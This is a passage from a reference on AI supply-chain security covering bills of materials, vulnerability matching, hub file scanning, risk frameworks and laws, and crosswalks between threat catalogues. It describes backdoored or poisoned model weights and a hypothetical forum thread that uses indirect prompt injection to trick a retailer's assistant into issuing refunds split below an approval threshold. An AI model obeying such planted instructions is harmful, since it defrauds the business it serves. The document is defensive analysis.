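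Matching a component to known flaws depends on the record and the vulnerability database using the same name for it. Some databases identify products by Common Platform Enumeration (CPE), which *TAIBOM* (2025) describes as a standardised naming scheme for software components. CISA therefore asks authors to include every identifier they have for a component, but acknowledges that there is no universal solution yet.

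A match shows only that the flawed component is present. The flaw might be in the library's image code, which the retailer's assistant never uses. A VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) statement records whether a vulnerability affects a particular product, with a status of affected, not affected, fixed or under investigation. If the retailer had bought its assistant from a supplier, the supplier could publish a statement that the product is not affected because nothing in it calls the image code. The retailer's scanner could then drop the alert automatically.

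A VEX statement is a supplier's own judgement about whether a vulnerability affects its product. It can save a security team a lot of work, since a long list of dependencies produces many alerts that don't matter. CISA's condition is that the source of the statement must be trustworthy. A supplier that hasn't investigated can still choose "not affected", even though the honest answer is "under investigation".

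### Why poisoned weights rarely match anything

The same search usually finds nothing for a backdoored model, for several reasons.

Vendors usually fix a CVE by releasing a newer version of the product without the flaw. This remedy suits a poisoned upload poorly because the model already does what its uploader wanted. The hub would naturally delete the model, which warns future visitors but not the companies that already have a copy.

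The lack of version numbers is another obstacle. An advisory for a library can cover "every version before 0.9.3" because the numbers have an order. Models on a hub often have only commit hashes, and nobody can tell which of two hashes came first without the repository's history.

Modified copies make it even harder to match models to known flaws. People convert, merge and fine-tune popular models and upload the results under new names, each with a different hash. A backdoor may survive in some of these copies but not others, so an advisory would have to list each affected copy or rely on lineage records, which many models lack.

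Finally, a flaw in a model is hard to locate. In a software library, an engineer can point to the line of code that makes it vulnerable. In a backdoored model, an engineer who has found the trigger can show the response it produces, but can't single out any one of the model's billions of parameters as the mistake.

Naming a model is easier than matching it to known flaws. Package URLs have a type for Hugging Face repositories, as the retailer's record shows, and Ecma International published the package URL scheme as a standard in December 2025. CISA also accepts commit hashes and identifiers computed from a component's contents, including the Software Hash Identifier, which ISO standardised in April 2025. These all identify a file or repository exactly, but a scanner can't match them to a flaw until somebody publishes a warning that contains the same identifier.

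A useful warning about weights would probably list the hash of each known bad file, the affected commits, and any descendants that researchers had tested. The hashes would catch exact copies, but the retailer runs a converted copy, which a scanner would find only by following the record's `pedigree` field or matching the original's package URL. This is a good reason to fill in `pedigree`, even though no advisory may ever use it.

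The existing system for tracking flaws suits the code around the weights much better than the weights themselves. A flaw in the library that loads a pickle file can have a CVE, a list of affected versions and a fix. The retailer may therefore be alerted quickly to a flaw in its loader but get no alert about the model that the loader opens.

### Scanning for unsafe files

When there is no advisory to match, hubs scan uploaded files instead. Measurements of these files are easy to misread because "unsafe" has at least two meanings. The 15.4% that Kellas and colleagues reported, for example, counts repositories with a model that PyTorch's restricted loader would block. Most of these models may be harmless and just need a function outside the permitted list, so the figure does not measure the share of malicious models.

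Hugging Face shows results from several outside scanners and uses the most severe one as the overall label. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) tested this system on files with known contents. The scanners flagged an ordinary malicious pickle. But Protect AI's and JFrog's scanners also raised warnings about harmless models that contained a small piece of their author's own code, and these models were labelled "Unsafe" overall.

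Taking the most severe result makes a missed attack less likely but passes on every scanner's false alarms. It also didn't prevent a more serious error in the same tests, where the hub labelled two malicious files "Safe" even though none of the scanners supported their less common format. A label such as "not scanned" would have been accurate and given users a reason to be careful.

These tests reveal kinds of error, but a few purpose-built files aren't enough to estimate the error rate for the whole hub. That rate matters a great deal because malicious files are presumably rare. If a hub had a million files, 100 of them malicious, a scanner that caught 95 of those and wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless files would raise 95 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones. A flagged file would then have less than a 1% chance of being malicious. Users who see that many false alarms will soon ignore the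 label.

A hub could estimate the real numbers by having specialists examine random samples of flagged and unflagged files. The unflagged sample would have to be large, because a scanner's misses are rare and spread among many harmless files. The study would still cover only files that run code, not backdoors in the weights.

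## Risk guidance and law that call for these documents

The retailer's engineers have kept a bill of materials, checked hashes and consulted ATLAS because they thought it sensible, but standards bodies and governments increasingly ask for the same kinds of evidence. Most of their texts are voluntary and bind the retailer only if a customer, insurer or partner writes them into a contract. Two EU laws are binding, but neither mentions an AI bill of materials or would require much of the retailer's assistant in its present form. In the United States, each federal agency decides whether to require an SBOM from its suppliers.

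### Managing risk across an organisation

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is a voluntary guide for any organisation that designs, develops, deploys or uses AI. Its four functions are Govern (policies and responsibilities), Map (the system's context and parts), Measure (testing) and Manage (what the organisation does about the risks it finds).

Each function consists of numbered outcomes, several of which concern third-party components. Govern 6 calls for policies on third-party software and data and a plan for when a supplier's system fails. Map 4 covers the risks and controls of each component. Under Manage 3, an organisation keeps monitoring third-party resources, including pre-trained models, after launch.

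NIST does not specify what form the evidence must take. For Map 4, the retailer could use its bill of materials as the list of components and write the relevant ATLAS techniques beside each one. For Manage 3, an assessor would also want evidence that somebody had used the list, such as dated searches for new CVEs with a note of what the engineers did about each match.

The framework dates from January 2023, and NIST is revising it. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. These subjects have little to do with third-party components, so the outcomes above may well remain. Their numbers could still change, so a contract that cites Map 4 should also cite version 1.0.

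On 26 July 2024, NIST released a generative AI profile to accompany its *AI Risk Management Framework*, according to the framework's web page. The profile includes "value chain and component integration" among its 12 risks and suggests what an inventory of generative AI systems could contain, such as the origin of the data, known issues from CVE and incident databases, and the name and version of the underlying model. This is close to an AI bill of materials, though NIST doesn't call it one. An appendix also suggests asking suppliers for ordinary SBOMs.

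ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is more formal, because an outside auditor can certify an organisation against it. It sets requirements for a management system, meaning the policies, roles, records and reviews through which an organisation controls its work with AI. An annex lists controls, and the organisation writes a statement explaining which it applies and why it leaves out the rest. Some controls cover information that also belongs in a bill of materials, such as the data and tools used and where the data came from. Another requires a process to ensure that suppliers' products fit the organisation's approach to AI.

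A certificate shows that the retailer has a process for choosing models, but not that the model it chose is sound. The retailer could pass an audit with "unknown" entered for its base model's training data, if it had followed its own process for such cases. A company may also certify one part of its business and sell a product from another, so a buyer should ask what the certificate covers.

### NIST's guidance for developers

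Engineers need more specific instructions than a management standard provides. SP 800-218A, published in July 2024, adapts NIST's general guide on secure software development for generative AI and other large models. It addresses companies that make models, build systems from them or buy such systems. The retailer belongs to the last two groups, and its adapter arguably puts it in the first as well.

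SP 800-218A adds a practice for checking training and fine-tuning data before use, including looking for signs of poisoning and tracking provenance where it is known. It also recommends that anyone who acquires a model, dataset or adapter verify its integrity and provenance and scan it for malicious content. The general guide, SP 800-218, suggests an SBOM as one way to share provenance data. The retailer's evidence would be the hash and signature checks on its base model, the scan results, and a record of how engineers cleaned the support tickets.

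These recommendations are voluntary, as are two newer, unfinished NIST projects. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) appeared as a preliminary draft on 16 December 2025 and applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. According to NIST, it covers three overlapping areas: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and thwarting attackers who use AI. Seven of its nine authors came from MITRE.

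The comment period closed on 30 January 2026, and NIST held three online working sessions that spring. NIST's project page, *Cyber AI Profile*, still gives the status as "Reviewing Comments" and lists no later draft. The retailer could use the December draft for ideas, but a contract should not refer to it as a settled standard.

The other project is a set of control overlays. SP 800-53 is NIST's catalogue of security controls, and an overlay selects and adapts controls from it for one kind of system. US agencies have to use SP 800-53 for their own systems, so the overlays could eventually have more practical effect than the profile. A bill of materials could support two controls already in the catalogue, one for keeping an inventory of components (CM-8) and one for recording provenance (SR-4).

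NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists five planned use cases, including generative assistants and single agents. The retailer's assistant could fall under either, but the newest draft covers only predictive AI. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026) is an annotated outline from January whose content NIST intends to include in two later reports, NISTIR 8605 and 8605A. The overlays will also draw on SP 800-218A and NIST's taxonomy of attacks.

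Both projects recently changed their names because of an executive order of 29 September 2026, which tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" (text printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*). The Cyber AI Profile became the Cyber SI Profile, and the overlays went from COSAiS to COSIS. Agencies don't have to change older documents, so a search for NIST's guidance may need both sets of names.

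### ETSI's baseline requirements

*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025), from the European standards body ETSI, has the most specific requirements of any voluntary text here. Its 13 principles cover an AI system from design to disposal. Each principle contains numbered provisions, which use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. According to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, the standard builds on the British government's code of practice and on earlier guidelines from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and CISA.

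ETSI adopted EN 304 223 on 8 December 2025 and gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to publish it and withdraw any conflicting standards. The deadline applies to those bodies, not to the retailer. The Estonian edition, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no related EU directive or regulation, so following the standard apparently gives a company no legal presumption that it meets the AI Act. Some officially recognised standards do provide such a presumption.

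ETSI assigns duties by role, and one organisation can have several. The retailer is a developer because it adapts a model, a system operator because it runs the assistant, and a data custodian because it controls the tickets. Among other things, it would have to:

- keep a "comprehensive inventory" of its assets and how they connect
- give the system only those permissions on other systems that it needs to function
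- document where publicly sourced training data came from and how the model uses it
- publish hashes for any model components it shares with others
- log what users and the system do

ETSI requires an inventory but not an SBOM, so an accurate spreadsheet would suffice, although a CycloneDX file is easier to compare with new advisories. For public data, ETSI recommends recording at least the address of each page and the time of collection, because people tend to discover poisoning after training, if at all. A developer who hears that someone tampered with a website in March can then check whether it collected the site's pages before or after that.

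The bibliography of ETSI EN 304 223 lists several documents described in this reference, including "MITRE ATLAS™: 'Mitigations'", "OWASP AI Exchange" and CISA's "Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)". ETSI repeats the relevant ones at the start of each principle. The SBOM reference appears under the principle on supply chains, and ATLAS appears under threat modelling and other principles. ETSI cites the first edition of NIST's taxonomy, although the revised edition came out nine months before the standard. An organisation can conform to the standard without consulting any of these references.

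### Writing up a poorly documented model

Under Provision 5.2.3-2, for example, a system operator that uses a model or component that is "not well-documented or secured" must be able to justify the decision in writing. It must also assess the risk, apply controls and share the documentation with end-users. A related provision requires the operator to run its own evaluations of any released model it intends to use.

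The retailer's base model qualifies because nobody outside the laboratory knows what was in its training data. The invented file below would cover the main points.

| ETSI provision | What the retailer writes | Where the facts come from |
|---|---|---|
| Justify the choice (5.2.3-2) | The engineers compared four open-weight models. None had a full record of its training data. This one did best on past customer questions, and its maker signs the files. | Model cards, bill of materials, test results |
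| Assess the risk (5.1.2-4 and 5.2.3-2.1) | The model may contain a backdoor. Anyone who knew the trigger could obtain refunds of up to £50 without a member of staff seeing them. | ATLAS or the NIST taxonomy for the attack; the data flow entry for what it could reach |
| Apply controls (5.2.3-2.1) | Staff already approve refunds above £50. From next month, the refund tool will also check the order database and stop after £500 a day. | Security controls entry, updated after the change |
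| Re-run evaluations (5.2.3-3) | Results from 500 test conversations, with the date and the hash of the model tested | Test report; hash from the bill of materials |
| Inform users (5.2.3-2.2) | A help page explains that the assistant uses another company's model, that its training data is partly unknown, and how to reach a person. | A plain summary of the rows above |

The exercise is most likely to lead to a change in the second row. The £50 threshold limits each refund but not the total, so an attacker who opened 200 chats and claimed £49 in each could take £9,800 before anyone had to approve a payment. No catalogue or bill of materials contains that figure, so an engineer has to work it out from the attack, the data flow and the threshold. The daily limit in the next row comes from that calculation.

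In the last row, ETSI's wording read literally requires the retailer to share the full documentation with customers, including the exact threshold below which nobody checks a refund. That would help attackers more than shoppers. But ETSI also specifies "in an accessible way", which arguably permits a summary, and a sensible retailer would publish only that.

ETSI also doesn't define "well-documented". Jewitt and colleagues could trace only about a quarter of the models they studied back to training data, so a strict reading would require a file like this for most models on the hub. The retailer could at least reuse the file as evidence for Map 4 in the NIST framework and for the supplier control in ISO/IEC 42001.

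### Joint agency guidance on AI supply chains

New Zealand's cybersecurity agency, NCSC-NZ, published *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), joint guidance on AI supply chains, on 6 March 2026. The text revises earlier Australian guidance. The Australian Signals Directorate's summary of the changes, also titled *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), lists partner agencies from Canada, Singapore, South Korea, Japan, New Zealand, the UK and the US. The US partner is the National Security Agency, not CISA.

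Unlike the texts from NIST, ISO and ETSI, this guidance explicitly calls for an AI bill of materials. The agencies say organisations should "require and maintain an AI Bill of Materials (AIBOM)" as well as an SBOM, or keep equivalent documents. Organisations should also prefer models whose AIBOM lists training data sources and known limitations. The guidance is not binding, and the agencies leave each organisation to choose its priorities through its own risk assessment. The guidance does not list the fields an AIBOM should contain, but the G7 agencies provided a list two months later.

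The revision added sections on testing models' performance and on quarantining outside data. To quarantine new forum threads, the retailer would store them on an isolated system, scan them for malicious content and poisoning, and index only those that passed. This would help against obvious attacks, but probably not against a thread that only gave a false returns policy.

NCSC-NZ attaches a "key question" to each risk, such as "How do you verify that a saved model is not compromised?" These questions may be the most useful part for the retailer, because a purchasing manager can send them to a supplier unchanged. The case studies are less helpful. One mentions that "several organisations" were victims of data poisoning, without naming them or explaining what happened, so a reader can't judge how common or serious the attacks were.

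The guidance also cites the catalogues and lists by name. It maps in general to ATLAS "under AI Supply Chain Compromise" and gives identifiers from NIST's taxonomy for most of the risks to data and models. For risks specific to language models, it recommends "OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications" but links to the 2025 edition, which OWASP has since replaced. The reading list includes the "CycloneDX Machine Learning Bill of Materials" and OWASP's machine learning top ten, which never got past a draft, but not SPDX. A retailer using the reading list would need to check each item for a newer version.

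### The EU AI Act's high-risk rules

The EU's AI Act is binding, and its most detailed documentation duties apply to high-risk systems, which include AI for certain listed uses, such as recruitment, and AI in certain regulated products. A shop's support assistant is not on the list, but it would probably be covered if the retailer let it decide which customers could pay in instalments, because the list includes assessing people's creditworthiness.

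Article 11 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to write technical documentation before launch and keep it up to date. A company that builds a system and uses it under its own name counts as a provider, so a retailer that builds its own high-risk system would have this duty itself. Annex IV lists the required contents, which include software versions, any third-party pre-trained systems or tools and how the provider used or modified them, and the origin and preparation of the training data. The provider must also describe human oversight, testing and cybersecurity measures.

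The Act doesn't mention SBOMs or AI bills of materials, and it doesn't prescribe a machine-readable format. The retailer could take the parts on components and datasets from its bill of materials but would have to write much of the rest as prose. Annex IV also doesn't mention hashes, which CISA and the G7 recommend, so a provider could describe its base model accurately without giving an inspector a way to check that the file on the server is that model.

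Article 15 covers cybersecurity and requires providers to have measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, inputs designed to make the model err, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model. The list does not name prompt injection, though a hostile forum thread is arguably an input designed to make the model err. A threat catalogue can help a provider show that it considered the relevant attacks, but the provider has to test the system itself to show that the defences work.

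These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Leaseurope, a trade body for the leasing industry, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products.

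### The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models

The retailer's base model is probably a general-purpose model, meaning one that can perform a wide range of tasks and that others can build into their own systems. The Act's duties for providers of these models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the new dates for high-risk systems don't affect these duties. Providers of models released before then have until August 2027 to comply.

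Under Article 53, a provider must keep technical documentation for the authorities and give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits. It must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Many providers follow a voluntary code of practice that includes a standard documentation form. The form has fields for any general-purpose model that the provider's model builds on and for evidence of authenticity, such as a hash. It is perhaps the nearest thing to an AI bill of materials connected with the Act, though it is a form for people to complete rather than a machine-readable schema.

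The retailer may not receive this information, however. The Act exempts providers of free and open-source models from the first two duties if the weights and certain other details are public, unless the model poses "systemic risk". A company that chooses such a model for its openness could therefore have a weaker legal claim to documentation than a customer of a closed model. It would still have the public training summary, which describes the main data sources in general terms. The summary could show that a model was trained on web pages, but would rarely show whether a particular poisoned page was among them.

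For models with systemic risk, Article 55 requires adequate cybersecurity for the model and the infrastructure it runs on. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A retailer that trains a small adapter uses far fewer. It probably doesn't become the provider of a general-purpose model either, since the European Commission's guidelines set the threshold for a modification at about a third of the compute used to train the original model.

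### The Cyber Resilience Act's SBOM duty

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) explicitly requires manufacturers to produce an SBOM for hardware and software products sold or otherwise supplied in the EU. The law has been in force since 10 December 2024, but the SBOM requirement applies only from 11 December 2027.

The manufacturer must draw up an SBOM in a common, machine-readable format, covering "at the very least the top-level dependencies" (Springlex, 2024). CycloneDX and SPDX would both be natural choices, though the law names neither. The law sets a lower standard than CISA's 2026 list, which covers dependencies at every level.

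The law has no separate category for models or datasets, and it's doubtful whether weights belong in the SBOM at all. It defines an SBOM as a record of components in a product's "software elements", and software as computer code, so a supplier could argue, as under CISA's list, that a SafeTensors file is not code. The Commission can specify the format and contents of these SBOMs, so it could settle the question by requiring an entry for each model. Until then, a manufacturer that wants a useful record should list its models.

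Customers may never see the SBOM. In slides on the proposed law, the European Commission (2023) said that manufacturers would include it in their technical documentation and give it to market surveillance authorities on request, but would not have to publish it. The final text kept this approach. CRA Guide's *Software Bill of Materials* quotes the provision, which has manufacturers tell users where to find the SBOM only "if the manufacturer decides" to share it. A small shop that buys a chat assistant would therefore need a contract clause to get a copy.

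The slides also excluded services, especially software that customers use over the internet, but included remote processing that forms part of a product. The retailer's assistant runs on its own website, so it is probably outside the law. That could change if the retailer built the assistant into a phone app, because the app is a product and might not work as intended without its server.

Some products covered by the Cyber Resilience Act are also high-risk AI systems under the AI Act. Such a product counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements if it meets the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements, including the SBOM duty, and its declaration of conformity shows the level of protection that Article 15 of the AI Act demands. An SBOM can therefore help a manufacturer comply with the AI Act, even though that Act does not mention one.

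### SBOMs in US federal procurement

*Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026) sets out the current US position. Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how federal agencies buy and manage technology. His memorandum, M-26-05, issued on 23 January 2026, rescinded two earlier ones, M-22-18 and M-23-16, on the grounds that they "prioritized compliance over genuine security investments".

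Under M-26-05, agencies "may choose to adopt contractual terms" that require a software producer to provide a current SBOM on request, but they have no general duty to ask for one. For cloud platforms, Vought adds that such a term should cover the production environment as it runs, which is more useful than a list of what the supplier originally installed. Agencies must still keep a complete inventory of their own software and hardware.

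M-22-18 required software producers to sign a form attesting that they followed NIST's secure development practices, but it already let agencies decide whether to ask for an SBOM as well. The rescission therefore changes less for SBOMs than for the form, which is now optional too. Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) describes the result as a shift from uniform requirements to an approach that differs by agency. A supplier might have to give one agency both an SBOM and a signed form while another asks for neither.

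The memorandum does not mention models or datasets. An agency that wanted an AI bill of materials would have to require one in its contract, and could use the G7 list to specify the contents. The memorandum cites the 2025 draft of CISA's minimum elements. CISA published the final list six months after the memorandum, so a new contract should cite the final version.

### What each instrument asks for

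The last column lists the documents that could supply at least part of the evidence. The organisation would usually also need test results or records of its own decisions.

| Instrument | Force | Evidence asked for | Document that supplies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI RMF 1.0 and generative AI profile | Voluntary; framework under revision | Component risks, controls and continued monitoring | AI bill of materials; ATLAS for threats; advisory searches |
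| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary, but auditors can certify it | Records of data, tools and suppliers | AI bill of materials; supplier assessments |
| NIST SP 800-218A | Voluntary | Integrity and provenance of acquired models and data | Hashes, signatures, attestations, SBOM |
| NIST Cyber AI Profile and control overlays | Drafts | Not yet settled | Probably inventories and provenance records |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Voluntary European standard | Asset inventory, threat analysis, reasons for using poorly documented parts | AI bill of materials; ATLAS or NIST taxonomy; risk file |
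| Joint agency guidance, March 2026 | Voluntary | AI bill of materials and SBOM, or equivalent | CycloneDX or SPDX file with the G7 elements |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Binding from 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 in products | Technical documentation; defences against poisoning and other attacks | AI bill of materials for components and data; threat catalogue; test reports |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Binding since 2 August 2025, with exemptions for open-source models | Model documentation; public training summary | Documentation form from the code of practice; model card |
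| Cyber Resilience Act | SBOM duty binding from 11 December 2027 | SBOM with at least top-level dependencies | CycloneDX or SPDX file |
| US memorandum M-26-05 | Binds agencies; suppliers only through contracts | Agency inventory; supplier's SBOM if the agency asks | CycloneDX or SPDX file with CISA's 2026 elements |

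## How entries in one document map to entries in another

The retailer often needs the same evidence for several documents. Its risk file cites ATLAS, its customers ask about OWASP entries, and its bill of materials follows the G7 list. A crosswalk, a table matching entries in one document to entries in another, could save the retailer from gathering the same evidence three times. But many crosswalks pair entries without stating how they are related.

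### What a row can mean

A row in a crosswalk can stand for any of these relations:

- Same: both entries cover the same cases. ATLAS and NIST each have an entry for indirect prompt injection, and the two are nearly identical.
- Broader or narrower: one entry contains the other. OWASP's Prompt Injection includes the direct kind as well, so it is broader than either of those two.
- Overlapping: the entries share some cases, but each also covers others.
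- Addresses: one entry is a control and the other is a threat that it reduces. A refund cap addresses prompt injection but doesn't resemble it.
- Evidence: one entry is a recorded fact that helps someone judge the other, as a file's hash helps to detect tampering.

The crosswalk that NIST lists between the AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001 pairs entries without showing how they are related. It pairs Govern 1.6, which calls for a way to inventory AI systems, with five ISO items, including those on data, tooling and human resources. The retailer could document its engineers' skills under the human resources item and still have no list of its AI systems. The five items at most overlap with Govern 1.6, but the crosswalk would look the same if each were equivalent to it.

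Similar titles cause many of these errors. The Art of Service's *Cross-Framework Mapping*, a compliance company's audit of its own data, describes a criterion titled "Access to cloud customer data" in C5, the German cloud security standard. The criterion requires the provider to notify customers within 72 hours when someone accesses their data. It doesn't restrict access, but the company's data matched it to access restrictions in eight other frameworks. Counting the rows wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the matches made the criterion appear unusually well covered.

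### Who makes crosswalks, and how

The OWASP GenAI Security Project's 2026 Top 10 for LLM applications includes mappings to ATLAS, CWE, NIST's frameworks and the project's own agentic list. SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports mappings to nine external frameworks and taxonomies. Cyber Security News places the mappings in Appendix A and names eight targets, two of them OWASP's own lists. It names NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and that framework's generative AI profile, but not NIST's taxonomy of attacks, so readers may have to link OWASP entries to NIST attack classes themselves.

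OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk*, published on 1 September 2026, links 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks. OWASP presents it as a way to find which controls address a risk, so its rows mostly express the "addresses" relation. However, one of the frameworks is ATLAS, which consists mostly of attacks, so users still have to check whether a row leads to a defence or to another description of the problem.

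NIST publishes a list of crosswalks, most of which come from other organizations. Microsoft supplied the one for ISO/IEC 42001, and Singapore, South Korea and the software trade group BSA each mapped their own framework or guidebook to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. The last three know their own texts well, but they also benefit from appearing compatible with NIST. According to NIST's *Crosswalk Documents*, staff check that a submission reflects the NIST framework accurately. NIST doesn't endorse the other document or claim that either one fully covers the other. Japan's AI Safety Institute compared terminology in April 2024 and then concepts that September.

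A crosswalk can also record its relations in a machine-readable format. IBM's *Preparing taxonomy mappings* explains how contributors to its AI Atlas Nexus project link one list of risks to another using SSSOM, a file format for mappings with a column for the relation. Contributors can write the rows by hand or generate them semi-automatically, and IBM strongly recommends careful review in both cases.

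The outside developers' edition of the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's list matches each of the 50 elements to a term in a shared vocabulary for bills of materials. It uses relations from SKOS, a web standard for linking vocabularies, and classes 29 of the matches as exact and 21 as close. SKOS allows programs to chain exact matches but not close ones. If A exactly matches B and B exactly matches C, a program may conclude that A exactly matches C.

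The edition treats the dataset hash as an exact match for "component hash" but the model hash as only a close match, although the model hash fits the term just as well. If both were exact matches, a program could conclude that a model hash and a dataset hash are the same thing, which is probably why no term in the edition has more than one exact match. SKOS also has a relation for narrower terms, which would have been more accurate for both hashes.

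### Tracing a tampered base model

Suppose a stranger copies the laboratory's model, adds a backdoor and uploads the copy to the hub, and the retailer downloads it. No single published crosswalk links attacks all the way to controls, so the relations below are this reference's own interpretation.

| From | To | Relation | What drops out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS: AI Supply Chain Compromise: Model (AML.T0010.003) | NIST: backdoor poisoning (NISTAML.023) | Overlapping | The route by which the model reached the retailer |
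| NIST: backdoor poisoning | OWASP: Supply Chain (LLM04) and Data and Model Poisoning (LLM05) | Overlaps with the first, narrower than the second | The attacker's goal, access and knowledge |
| The two OWASP entries | G7: model identifier, producer, hash value and dependency relationship | Evidence | How the model behaves |
| The G7 elements | Control: verify the model's integrity and provenance (NIST SP 800-218A) | Evidence that the control needs | Anything wrong with the laboratory's original |

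The ATLAS and NIST entries for the first step overlap only partly. The ATLAS technique includes a model file that runs hostile code, which NIST mostly leaves out. The NIST class includes a customer who poisons the support tickets, which falls outside the ATLAS technique because it involves no acquired model.

The second step leads to two OWASP entries because the model is both an untrustworthy acquisition and poisoned. Some schemas can't easily record both. AWS's *OWASP Top 10 for Large Language Model Applications* describes a format called OMA, whose main OWASP field holds exactly one code per risk, with any others in a separate list of references. If the retailer put LLM04 in the main field, a search of that field for poisoning would miss the backdoored model.

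The third step moves from a risk to facts about a component. If the engineer computed the hash from the file he downloaded, the recorded hash will match that file even though it is the wrong model. The G7 elements don't show whether he compared the hash with anything. The control in the last row is to check it against a hash or signature from the laboratory itself, and the stranger's copy would fail that check.

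These relations can't be chained safely. The hash check helps with LLM04, and LLM04 overlaps with backdoor poisoning, so a program that ignored the relation types might report that the check protects against backdoors in general. But if a customer plants a backdoor through the support tickets, the retailer trains the bad adapter itself, and the check passes because every hash is correct.

### Tracing a hostile forum thread

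The names match better for the forum thread that promises a refund. ATLAS's indirect prompt injection (AML.T0051.001) and NIST's class of the same name cover almost the same attacks. ATLAS adds the attacker's immediate aim, and NIST classifies the attack by its final goal, here an integrity violation. OWASP's LLM01 also covers instructions that a customer types directly, so a control chosen for it, such as a filter on customers' messages, might never examine the thread.

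The bill of materials is much less useful here, since every component is sound. Its system data flow element can show that text from a public forum reaches a model whose output reaches the refund tool. A reader can tell from this that the attack is possible, but not whether the assistant would follow instructions in the forum thread.

The retailer could record its refund cap under the G7's security controls. It can choose that control without knowing which ATLAS or NIST entry applies.

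Looser crosswalks can make even this simple case confusing. The *LLM Threat Coverage Atlas*, an independent online project, groups ATLAS's prompt injection technique with three OWASP entries, one of them from the agentic list, and with ATT&CK's Obfuscated Files or Information (T1027). Obfuscation hides an attack, but the forum thread could be written in plain English. The group also includes MAP and MEASURE, two entire functions of NIST's risk framework, which are too general to guide an engineer. The project marks this row as a domain-level mapping and says that it derives more detailed technique labels from keywords.

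### How much of the OWASP list a G7 record covers

The same comparison can be made for all ten entries in the 2026 list. Assume that a supplier has filled in every G7 element accurately, which few suppliers could do at present. The marks follow this rule:

- Direct: a reader can detect a central problem under the entry by comparing the record with information that publishers routinely provide, such as hashes and security advisories.
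- Partial: an element calls for a fact that would make the risk higher or lower than in an otherwise similar system, but the reader would still have to test or inspect the system.
- None: no element calls for such a fact.

The security controls and security metrics elements don't count, because an author can put almost anything in them.

| OWASP 2026 entry | Evidence | Deciding element or gap |
|---|---|---|
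| LLM01 Prompt Injection | Partial | Data flow shows whether outside text reaches the model. |
| LLM02 Sensitive Information Disclosure | Partial | Dataset sensitivity shows whether the model trained on private data. |
| LLM03 Excessive Agency | Partial | Data flow shows which services the output reaches, but not what limits apply. |
| LLM04 Supply Chain | Direct | Identifiers, versions and hashes can reveal a vulnerable library or an altered model. |
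| LLM05 Data and Model Poisoning | Partial | Dataset provenance shows who could have planted examples. |
| LLM06 Unbounded Consumption | None | No element covers how much computing one user can trigger. |
| LLM07 Misinformation | Partial | The model description includes known weaknesses. |
| LLM08 Hidden Context Exposure | None | No element covers the instructions and other hidden text that the model receives. |
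| LLM09 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | Partial | Data flow shows whether staff documents enter an index that customers search. |
| LLM10 Improper Output Handling | Partial | Data flow shows whether output goes to a web page or another program. |

One entry maps directly, seven map partially and two have no match. The mapping is this report's own interpretation, and neither OWASP nor the G7 agencies have endorsed it.

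Two of the marks were hard to decide. Poisoning would be marked direct if people regularly published hashes of poisoned datasets, but they rarely do. For Unbounded Consumption, an author might record a maximum message length under input and output properties, but this doesn't limit how many operations an agent performs, since one short request can trigger hundreds.

Four of the partial marks, for LLM01, LLM03, LLM09 and LLM10, depend on the data flow element alone. If a supplier wrote only "customer messages go in and answers come out" there, those four would drop to none, and the count would be one direct, three partial and six none. Counting anything an author could mention under security controls would instead give one direct and nine partial. The marks for LLM02, LLM04, LLM05 and LLM07 are the same in all three counts.

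### Published gap analyses

Cisco, which sells security products, published a broader comparison in December 2025, the *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*. It grades ATLAS, NIST's taxonomy, OWASP, industry frameworks and Cisco's own framework "yes", "partial" or "no" on a series of subjects. On content safety, ATLAS and OWASP get "no", NIST and the industry frameworks get "partial", and only Cisco's framework gets "yes".

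Cisco chose both the subjects and the grades, so its own framework's good result isn't surprising. A "no" may reflect a document's purpose rather than a defect. MITRE built ATLAS to describe attacks on AI systems, and a company worried about offensive answers can use another document alongside it. The grades help buyers who might otherwise assume that one document covers everything. But they predate the 2026 OWASP list, and a one-word grade doesn't show which entries it is based on.

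Crosswalks for AI could borrow quality checks from medicine, where a wrong match between two coding systems can put the wrong diagnosis in a patient's record. SNOMED International maintains a large clinical vocabulary, and its *General quality assurance principles for maps* calls for a record of who created and reviewed each map, when, and how. It also suggests measuring how often reviewers agree and validating maps against the original data rather than other coded results.

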